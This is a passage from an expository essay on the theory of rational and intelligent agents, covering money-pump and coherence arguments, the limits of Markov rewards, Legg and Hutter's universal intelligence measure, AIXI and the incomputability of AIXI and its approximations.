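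One commenter responded with a proof that if an agent puts a price on every swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof, and both agreed that putting a price on every swap already assumes completeness. They still disagreed, mostly about what should be called a "coherence theorem". Thornley's objection considerably weakens the argument, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness. Bales suspects that the pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves, but does not develop the point.

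### What competence requires

Bales has a different reason for rejecting the first premise: nobody has found a money pump for continuity. *Money-Pump Arguments* offers only something that is "almost" one. Suppose a patient would rather live with a limp than accept any risk of death, however small, to cure it. She will pay one cent to remove a risk of death from her treatment, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. This may seem odd, but she gets a safer treatment for her money, so she suffers no guaranteed loss.

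The second premise is also doubtful, since successful organisations can have circular preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol run a company by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies keep voting this way in competitive markets, presumably because few rivals get the chance to run a money pump on them. Fraudsters and bullies can also exploit an agent whose preferences are consistent.

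Removing every inconsistency also has drawbacks. No feasible computation can find the action with the highest expected utility in a detailed model of the world. Effort put into consistency is also unavailable for other improvements, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations where exploitation is likely. The argument reasonably supports this conclusion, which is much weaker than the claim that capable agents must maximise expected utility.

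### When every behaviour maximises something

A more basic problem is that maximising expected utility may be compatible with any behaviour. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades look like a money pump, but each could give the agent what it wants if it prefers a banana to an apple at noon, a carrot to a banana at one o'clock, and an apple to a carrot at two o'clock.

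Any agent, even one that repeatedly walks into a wall, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of what it did and 0 to every other history. If utility functions over complete histories are unrestricted, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility therefore gives no way to predict what it will do.

The statement has content again if we limit what utilities can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers values that depend only on the state of the world at some final time. Under that restriction, the fruit trader has clearly done badly if money has any value, because it ends with the same apple and three pennies less. But the restriction is a substantial assumption, since someone who wants to keep a promise or win a game without cheating cares about how the final state came about. Bales therefore thinks that predictions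 about AI systems require independent evidence about the systems' goals, and wonders whether that evidence might be more useful than the expected utility model.

Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by having the environment set the rewards in advance, instead of inferring a utility function from the agent's behaviour. An agent that walks into a wall all day therefore scores badly unless the environment rewards that behaviour. But their approach depends on whether rewards can express the goals that matter.

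### Whether rewards can express every goal

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action and are standard in reinforcement learning. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do.

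A simpler case shows why. Every night a robot passes an east door and then a west door, and it can lock each one or leave it open. Its owner wants exactly one door locked and does not mind which. Let the rewards be a for locking the east door, b for leaving it open, c for locking the west door and d for leaving it open. The two acceptable routines earn a + d and b + c, while the two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable routines cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

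Abel and colleagues generated random tasks for small environments, most of which had four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer needs to know where the agent will operate.

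The robot's problem disappears if its state includes whether it locked the east door, because the reward at the west door can then depend on that. Bowling and colleagues generalise this. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, and show that the four axioms are enough if a reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history, though calculating it may require a complete memory of the past.

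To obtain Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose an event t happens before either of two histories, A and B. The axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where t·A means t followed by A, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. An earlier event can therefore make the difference between two later histories matter less, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues express this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries:

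1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every event t and later history h. The utility of a history is then a sum of rewards, with γ discounting later ones. The robot owner's preferences violate the fifth axiom because leaving the west door open is better if the east door is locked and worse if the east door is open.

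This settles what the reward hypothesis requires, but not whether reasonable goals always meet those requirements. Goals with a fixed limit may not. Suppose the owner of a self-driving taxi wants as many trips as possible, provided the chance of an accident stays below 1% a night. Driving slowly allows six trips with a 0.5% chance of an accident, and driving fast allows ten with a 1.5% chance, so the owner prefers slow driving. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi goes out. Slow driving then averages three trips with a 0.25% chance of an accident, and fast driving averages five with a 0.75% chance. Both are within the limit, so the owner switches to fast driving. This violates independence, because adding the same chance of staying in the garage to both options has reversed the preference.

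An owner who assigned a numerical penalty to accidents would avoid the reversal. But regulators often set limits on average risk, and this is not obviously irrational. Another option is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several rewards can specify any set of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra power comes from giving up at least one of the axioms.

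Legg and Hutter's environments can base each reward on the whole history, so the counterexamples to Markov rewards do not apply to them. Their framework still leaves out goals that violate the original four axioms, such as the taxi owner's.

### Goals that outrank all others

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that ordinary numbers are the wrong scale for some goals. Adding any positive number to itself enough times gives a total that exceeds any other number. But a list of surgical errors could be endless, with each error significantly worse than the one before and all of them significantly better than killing the patient. If each step down the list adds at least some fixed amount to the penalty, the penalties eventually exceed any finite penalty for killing the patient.

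The fixed amount is essential to this argument. Without it, penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on would put the errors in the right order and never reach a penalty of 1 for death, though errors far down the list would differ by almost nothing. Alexander also argues that a very large number cannot always replace an infinite one, using a game with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1, while the blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th presses, and so on. If the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent wrongly switches to the red button after blue press 1,048,576, because the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away and the red button gives more over that many presses.

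Alexander's theorem shows a limit on what rewards can express, but an agent trained with ordinary rewards can still attempt a task that those rewards express imperfectly. His conclusion that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce artificial general intelligence therefore does not follow from the theorem.

An infinitely bad outcome violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Bowling and colleagues credit Melvin Hausner with showing in 1953 that utility theory can do without this axiom if it uses several numbers instead of one. In a *lexicographic* ranking, the agent compares the most important number first and uses the next only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for sequential decisions with lexicographic preferences. A surgeon with such preferences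 might minimise the chance of death first and consider pain only when options were equally safe. This surgeon would never replace a painful knee, because every operation carries some risk of death. Many patients accept that risk, which suggests that continuity describes their preferences better than a ranking that always puts avoiding death first.

### AIXI without rewards

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter change AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, so that it maximises the expected value of a utility function over whole histories instead of a sum of rewards. With such a general utility function, there may be no best way to act. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t has a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 2 yields 0.5, and pressing at step 10 yields 0.9. Waiting one more step always yields more, but an agent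 that never presses the button gets nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines the utility of the whole history to any desired precision. This condition is different from the continuity axiom. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because after a million steps of waiting the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1. A sum of bounded rewards is continuous if later rewards are discounted steeply enough that all rewards after some point together add almost nothing.

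A general utility function also has to cover histories that stop. Some of the programs that AIXI treats as possible environments eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out. Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways the agent can interpret this, either as its own death or as the program's failure to predict what comes next. For the second interpretation, they explore a rule by which the agent assumes the worst continuation.

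If the end of an agent's observations is treated as its death, the zero point of the reward scale affects its choices. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a dangerous action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 in total, and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards would not change the agent's choices if the interaction could never end. Here, it makes the safe policy worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent prefers the dangerous policy. Whoever writes the utility function therefore has to decide how good or bad it is for a history to end.

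## The universal intelligence measure of Legg and Hutter

Utilities and rewards measure how well an agent does at one task. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure how well it does in general, so they needed a way to combine its results from many tasks. They started with the meaning of intelligence given by psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers, and expressed each part of it mathematically.

### From seventy definitions to one sentence

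In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) list 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. The same three features recur as in the ten psychologists' definitions: an agent interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter base their working definition of intelligence on these features, defining it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

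Some of the three features are more common in the collection than others. None of the 18 dictionary and group definitions contains the word "goal", but nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers do. Most of the dictionaries list abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding. The working definition therefore fits the whole collection only if these abilities matter because they help an agent succeed, as Legg and Hutter believe. They accept that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct.

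Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, although they consider efficiency an important aim for AI research. Several AI researchers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, define intelligence partly as making good use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter disagree, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

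The measure accounts for how quickly an agent learns. An adult may solve a problem immediately because of experience, and an agent with unlimited time might solve it by trying every possible answer, which takes little intelligence. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

### The value of an agent in one environment

Let π be an agent and μ an environment. The *value* V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. If the interaction never ends, this total may be infinite. For example, an agent that earns 0.9 at every step and one that earns 0.2 would both have infinite totals, although the first is doing better.

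Reinforcement learning researchers usually solve this problem by discounting. They multiply the reward at step i by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

V(π, μ) = (1/Γ) × E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Here E means the expected value, and Γ is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 at ten steps away and 0.004 at a hundred. An agent with this discount hardly plans more than 20 steps ahead. Whatever the value of γ, some tasks need more foresight than it allows. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses, but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a different one for each γ.

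They considered dividing the reward at step i by i² instead. An agent would then look ahead roughly as far as it had already lived, much as people of 40 seldom plan beyond the next 40 years. In the end they chose something simpler, and counted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value is then just the expected total:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule if it pays up to $1 a round forever. We can fix it by paying 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds 1. The value of always making the same guess is then the average reward per round in the original game, which is 0.5 for guessing one head with fair coins.

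The cap removes γ from the formula, but each environment still determines when rewards arrive. Suppose a player needs ten rounds to work out that the coins are biased. In the version above, less than a thousandth of the total reward is left by then. If another version gave 1/1000 for each correct guess in the first thousand rounds and nothing afterwards, 99% would still be available. How much the measure favours fast learners therefore depends on how it weights environments with early and late rewards.

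Some critics found the cap unrealistic, because the universe does not limit anyone's total reward. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe doesn't give out rewards, and that a reward is an interpretation of what has happened, just as pain is an interpretation of touching a hot stove. Strictly, they say, a separate goal system should issue rewards based on the state of the environment, and the cap would apply to that system. They made this system part of the environment for simplicity, and kept it out of the agent because an agent that controlled its own rewards could always give itself the maximum.

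### Which environments count

The working definition covers a wide range of environments, so Legg and Hutter wanted to include as many as possible. They could not include every probability rule, because there are more such rules than finite descriptions, so nobody could write most of them down or run them on a computer. Most also have so little structure that an agent could learn nothing from them.

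The measure therefore includes only *computable* environments, whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can assign each coin toss a 50% chance of landing heads, though no program can predict a typical series of tosses. There are infinitely many computable environments, with no upper limit on their complexity.

Legg and Hutter say that no known law of physics, including the laws of quantum theory, is uncomputable in this sense. The real world might still not be computable, but if physicists discovered an uncomputable law, someone could base a new measure on a broader model of computation. Until then, an agent that copes with a wide range of computable environments would probably also cope with a world that those environments closely approximate.

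### Why simpler environments weigh more

When an agent's values are combined into a single score, some environments must count for more than others. A plain average is impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and if every weight were zero, every agent would score zero.

Legg and Hutter choose the weights by considering an agent that does not know which environment it is in, because many fit what it has seen so far. The usual advice in such cases is to follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, when an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, but its fifth is 58. People who answer 10 are preferring the simpler rule.

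Legg and Hutter measure the simplicity of an environment μ by its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ), the length in bits of its shortest program on a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves the weight, and an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long has 1/1024 the weight of one whose shortest program is 10 bits long. If each bit of a program were chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance of producing a particular n-bit program would likewise be 2⁻ⁿ.

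No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another. This guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1, even though there are infinitely many of them.

These weights help to explain Legg and Hutter's verdict on the game with twenty banknotes, where "Yes" wins a note every time until the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. A program in which "Yes" always wins a note is shorter than one with an exception for round 13. If the exception takes ten more bits, the deadly environment has 1/1024 of the simpler one's weight. That low weight may not be enough to justify saying "Yes", since a player might value his life at far more than 1,024 notes. But in another program of about the same length, saying "No" in round 13 gets the player shot. The two dangers roughly cancel out, so "Yes" has the higher expected reward.

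An environment can be complex without being difficult. For example, an extremely complicated environment might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every agent would get a perfect score even though none could predict what it would see next. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor concerns how complicated a hypothesis is, not how hard it is to earn rewards if the hypothesis is true.

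The argument from intelligence tests shows that people regard a preference for simple explanations as intelligent, but it gives weaker support to the weights. A person can agree that 10 is the best answer without agreeing that success in a simple environment should count 1,024 times as much as success in one whose program is ten bits longer.

### The full formula

The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the sum of its values in all the permitted environments, each multiplied by its weight:

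Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over the set E of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each part of the formula corresponds to part of the working definition: π is the agent, V is its ability to achieve goals, E is the wide range of environments, and the weights express Occam's razor. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist does perfectly in the most complex environment and badly in the others, while a generalist does well in the two simpler ones.

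| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Specialist's weighted value | Generalist's value | Generalist's weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| B | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| C | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.00625 |
| Total | | | about 0.069 | | about 0.281 |

The generalist scores about four times as high as the specialist. The specialist's perfect result in environment C adds only 0.031 to its total, less than the generalist would gain by raising its value in environment A from 0.8 to 0.95. An unweighted average would put their scores much closer together, at 0.40 and 0.53.

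In the real formula the sum has infinitely many terms and K is not computable, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score this way. The weights also depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter could still compare some simple agents by reasoning about which would do better in most environments.

### How the measure ranks simple agents

They considered five agents, each of which illustrates an ability that the measure should reward:

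| Agent | How it chooses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Picks every action at random | All patterns |
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | Plays chess very well and does nothing else | Nearly everything outside chess |
| Table learner | Records which rewards followed each action after each observation, then takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one 10% of the time | Patterns that depend on earlier steps |
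| Learner with two-step memory | Does the same, but takes the last two steps into account | Rewards that require a sacrifice first |
| Two-step planner | Also estimates the next two rewards instead of only the next one | Longer patterns and plans |

Legg and Hutter argue that the table learner scores higher than the random agent, because almost every environment has some regularity that the learner can use. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, which has a high value in chess but fails to use even trivial patterns in much simpler environments. They do not say whether Deep Blue beats the random agent.

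Memory helps in an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best strategy there is to alternate between "up" and "down". The learner with two-step memory can discover this, but the table learner cannot, because it does not relate its current action to the last one.

Planning helps in a game with a playground slide. At step k the agent can rest at the bottom for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb the ladder for a reward of 0. After climbing it always slides down at the next step, and sliding at step k earns 2⁻ᵏ. Starting at step 1, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0 + 1/4. An agent that rests forever collects 1/16 in total, and one that keeps climbing collects 1/3. But resting always offers the better immediate reward, so the table learner and the learner with two-step memory usually stay at the bottom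 and climb only when they choose to at random. The two-step planner looks far enough ahead to find that climbing earns more.

The order is intuitive, but Legg and Hutter support it with examples and general reasoning rather than calculated scores. An agent that must first learn the game would gain less from planning than the slide example suggests. The available rewards halve at every step, so an agent that discovers the slide after ten steps has missed almost all the reward. It would benefit more from environments that spread their rewards over a longer period.

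Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to prove which of two more sophisticated agents has the higher score. They do not know where humans would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

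The agent at the top of the scale is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, several years before the measure. It serves as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence in work that Genewein and colleagues published in 2026. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in a single line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

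Here aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward at step k, and m is the last step of the agent's life. The final sum covers every program q that would produce this series of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length. "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest result. In words, AIXI does the following at each step:

1. It considers every program that fits its whole history so far. Each program is a possible environment.
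2. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.
3. It works out the expected total reward of each possible action, averaging over what the environments might do and assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total, observes the result and discards every program that predicted something else.

Suppose only two programs fit the history. One is 3 bits long and rewards the agent for going left, and the other is 5 bits long and rewards it for going right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the first program as four times as likely as the second and goes left. If no reward arrives, it discards the first program and goes right from then on. AIXI has no separate learning procedure because it learns by discarding programs that fail.

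AIXI needs a last time step because an agent that lives forever can keep putting off its reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) imagines a worker who earns 100 days of holiday by working 10 days in a row, 10,000 days by working 100, and so on. Only holidays bring a reward. A worker with 110 days to live should work for 10 and rest for 100. With a longer life, the worker should start the holiday later, and a worker who never dies would never start it. Capping the total reward does not always prevent this. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example involving a button, in which the total never exceeds 1 but waiting is always better. The claim that AIXI attains the highest possible score is therefore safest if the agent has a finite life or discounts later rewards.

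### From prediction to action

AIXI grew out of a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff asked how to predict the next symbol in a sequence without knowing what produces it. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal computer, and defined the probability of a sequence as the chance that the computer's output begins with it. Sequences that short programs can produce are therefore more probable, but no program that fits the data has a probability of zero. Hutter connects this with Occam's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's view that we should keep every explanation that fits.

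This method makes a limited number of serious mistakes on any computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Its error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct symbol. The sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most about 0.35 × K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. For a 100-bit program, the sum is at most about 35. Each time the method gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, it adds more than 0.25 to the sum, so this can happen at most 138 times.

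Decision theory already explained how to choose actions when the probabilities of their results are known. Hutter replaced the known probabilities with Solomonoff's, extended so that they could depend on the agent's actions. Solomonoff's strong guarantees for prediction don't fully carry over to this setting, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Weather forecasters see the actual weather whatever they predicted, but an agent that turns left doesn't find out what would have happened if it had turned right.

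Hutter then used the same probabilities to compare agents. In his ordering, one agent is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward is at least as high after every possible history. Some pairs are left unranked because each agent does better than the other after some histories. Legg and Hutter derived the universal intelligence measure from this ordering, and it gives every agent a single number.

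Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, show why AIXI comes out on top. The weighted sum of an agent's values equals its value in one large environment ξ, a mixture of all the others in which each has its usual weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) = V(π, ξ)

In the example with three environments, this is like drawing environment A with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/8 and C with probability 1/32, and receiving no reward the rest of the time. The generalist's score of 0.281 is its expected reward before the draw. AIXI chooses its actions to maximise expected reward in such a mixture, so it gets the highest score by construction. Its top score is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence, because Hutter designed the ordering behind the measure to match AIXI.

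### What the optimality theorems prove

Legg and Hutter also point to theorems about how well AIXI performs. One is that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof is short. If such an agent existed, its weighted sum of values would be higher than AIXI's, which is impossible because AIXI has the highest possible weighted sum.

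This reasoning works for any positive weights, including very strange ones, so we learn little from it about how good AIXI is. A rival could do much better in a million environments without contradicting the theorem, as long as it did slightly worse in one. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves a stronger result that limits such trades. Suppose a rival scores 0.01 less than the best mixture agent in an environment with weight 1/4, and matches it everywhere else except in one environment with weight 1/32. The rival can gain at most 0.08 there, because the weight is eight times smaller.

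A *self-optimising* agent eventually earns as much reward per step, on average, as one that knew the environment from the start. Hutter also proves that if some agent is self-optimising in every environment of a class, then so is the agent that maximises expected reward over a mixture of that class. One such class consists of environments with a fixed set of states where the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent.

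Hutter shows with a simple example that no agent can be self-optimising in all computable environments. In each of two environments, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. "Left" leads to heaven in one environment and "right" does in the other, so whichever action an agent takes first, all its later rewards are 0 in one of them.

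Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. By 2012 Hutter more cautiously credited this property to "a variant" of AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that with some choices of prior AIXI never comes to act optimally. This refutes a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, judged from the situation it had got itself into. An agent that expects disaster from anything new may never try it, and so never learn that it was wrong. One remedy is to make the agent explore, for example by occasionally picking a possible environment at random and acting as if it were the real one.

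### Whether it only restates reinforcement learning

When Legg and Hutter presented their work, the most common objection was that it was obviously false. None of the critics who said this could explain why, even when one of the two chased a critic out of a conference centre and down the street to ask. The second most common objection was that the work was obviously true because it merely described reinforcement learning.

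In response to this second objection, Legg and Hutter agree that the formula follows quite easily from adding Occam's razor and some complexity theory to reinforcement learning, if one already regards reinforcement learning as the best general description of AI. But they say that nobody had combined these ideas in this way before, and that writing down a formula does not show that it describes intelligence. They offer three reasons to think it does: they derived it step by step from experts' definitions, it ranks simple agents sensibly, and it is closely linked to AIXI, which has proven optimality properties.

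The charge that the measure only restates reinforcement learning is unfair, because reinforcement learning has no rule for combining an agent's results in different environments, and the weighted sum provides one. The derivation and the ranking of simple agents give the measure reasonable support. The link to AIXI adds less, because AIXI's top score follows from the way Hutter constructed the ordering, and its Pareto optimality would hold for almost any weights. Neither result shows that 2^(−K) is the right weight for an environment.

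## Why the ideal agent and its measure cannot be computed

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, or write a program that chooses AIXI's actions. Both limits are proven, so faster computers will not remove them. Some versions of AIXI can be approximated, but the approximations with strong guarantees are far too slow to use.

### The first string that no short program produces

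No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. Such a string exists, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. If the first program takes up 10,000 bits, the search loop and the number "one million" might add a few hundred more. A program of under 11,000 bits would then print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if the first program is longer, because we can replace a million with a much larger number by adding only a few bits.

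The Kolmogorov complexity of environments is also uncomputable, since for every string there is an environment that displays it. Legg and Hutter's measure gives an environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so anyone who could calculate the weights could also calculate the complexities. This argument doesn't rule out calculating an agent's total score without the separate weights, but Genewein and colleagues confirm that neither the measure nor AIXI is computable.

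*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a separate argument that no program can choose AIXI's actions. Suppose one could. Someone could then build an environment that contains a copy of the program. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, say one in a thousand.

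AIXI follows the program and receives 0 every time. The average reward it expects from continuing to follow the program therefore shrinks and eventually drops below 0.001. The expected reward from deviating stays at least 0.001, because an environment whose predictions keep coming true never loses weight. AIXI should therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions. The argument works for any reference machine.

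### Getting closer without knowing how close

A computer can still approach some quantities that it cannot compute. To estimate the complexity of a string, it can run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. Suppose that after a week the record is 400 bits and a 90-bit program is still running. That program may print the string tomorrow or run forever. The record can only fall, and it eventually reaches the true complexity, but nobody can tell when it has, or how large the remaining error could be, as they can when calculating π.

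A quantity is *limit computable* if some procedure produces estimates that converge on it, even if no one can tell how close they are. Solomonoff's prediction of the next symbol in a sequence is limit computable. It is a ratio of two quantities whose estimates only rise, so the estimated ratio can move up or down as it converges.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. Hutter had earlier written that a procedure could approach AIXI's actions in this way. Leike and Hutter found that whether this is possible depends on the version of AIXI, and they identified two obstacles.

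Ties are one obstacle. If two actions are worth exactly 0.5 each, their estimates may keep overtaking each other, so the procedure never settles on an action. Either choice would be fine, but no general method can detect the tie. The problem disappears if the agent may take any action whose value is within some small margin ε of the best.

The other obstacle is that the original definition of AIXI for an infinite life counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. Applying it requires knowing whether an environment will continue forever, which no finite amount of computation can determine in general. The definition also favours an action that gives a reward of 0.01 followed by endless zeros over one that gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives before the end.

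| Version | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, infinite life, original definition | Not limit computable on some reference machines | Not limit computable on some reference machines |
| AIXI, infinite life, revised definition | Not computable; limit computability unsettled | Limit computable |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | Not computable; limit computability unsettled | Limit computable |
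| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | Limit computable | Computable |

The margin can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older, so allowing it has little downside. The last row shows that most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a limit-computable agent that explores deliberately, which AIXI may fail to do.

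These results meet Leike and Hutter's requirement, but the requirement is weak. A procedure that produced terrible actions for a trillion years and good ones afterwards would satisfy it. Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

### AIXItl, a computable version

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and called incomputability its major drawback. To address this, he proposed AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that choose each action within t steps of computation. The basic idea is to run them all and use the best answer.

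The difficulty is to recognise the best answer, because the true expected reward of following a program is itself incomputable. Hutter therefore has each program state how much reward it expects to earn, and admits only programs that provably never exaggerate. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it checks every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs of at most l bits that some proof shows never overstate their expected reward.
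2. At each step, it gives every remaining program t steps of computation to propose an action and state an expected reward. A program that runs out of time counts as promising 0.
3. It takes the action that comes with the highest promise, observes the result and repeats the second step.

Choosing each action takes time proportional to 2^l × t. Even setting l to 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters, allows roughly 10³⁰ programs. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Checking the proofs takes even longer. For proofs of up to p bits, the time is proportional to p² × 2^p, and p is normally much larger than l because a proof about a program has to describe the program.

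Hutter proves that AIXItl's claimed reward is always at least as high as that of any program within its limits whose claim has a short enough proof. The result does not cover a program that plays superbly but whose claim has no such proof. AIXItl may also switch programs from one step to the next, and a good program may do badly if it has to finish a plan that another one began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

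AIXItl is a finite procedure that does something similar to AIXI. But it needs about 2^l times as much computation as the programs it is compared with, so it does not solve the problem of bounded optimality, which is to find the program a given computer should run. Another approach, the "speed prior", also makes the agent computable by giving less weight to slow programs, but Genewein and colleagues consider the resulting agents impractical.

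### Finite problems that are still too hard

AIXI's definition accounts for how much an agent must observe, but not how much it must calculate. Hutter illustrates the difference with encrypted messages. Given the public key, AIXI needs almost no data to learn how to decrypt them, because a short program can describe how to find the two prime factors of a large number and apply a formula. However, running that program may take impractically long because the factors are hard to find.

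Similar difficulties arise for agents that don't involve Kolmogorov complexity. An agent that maximises expected utility has to work out probabilities, which Bayesian networks can store compactly. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that working out exact probabilities from such a network is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for doing so would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

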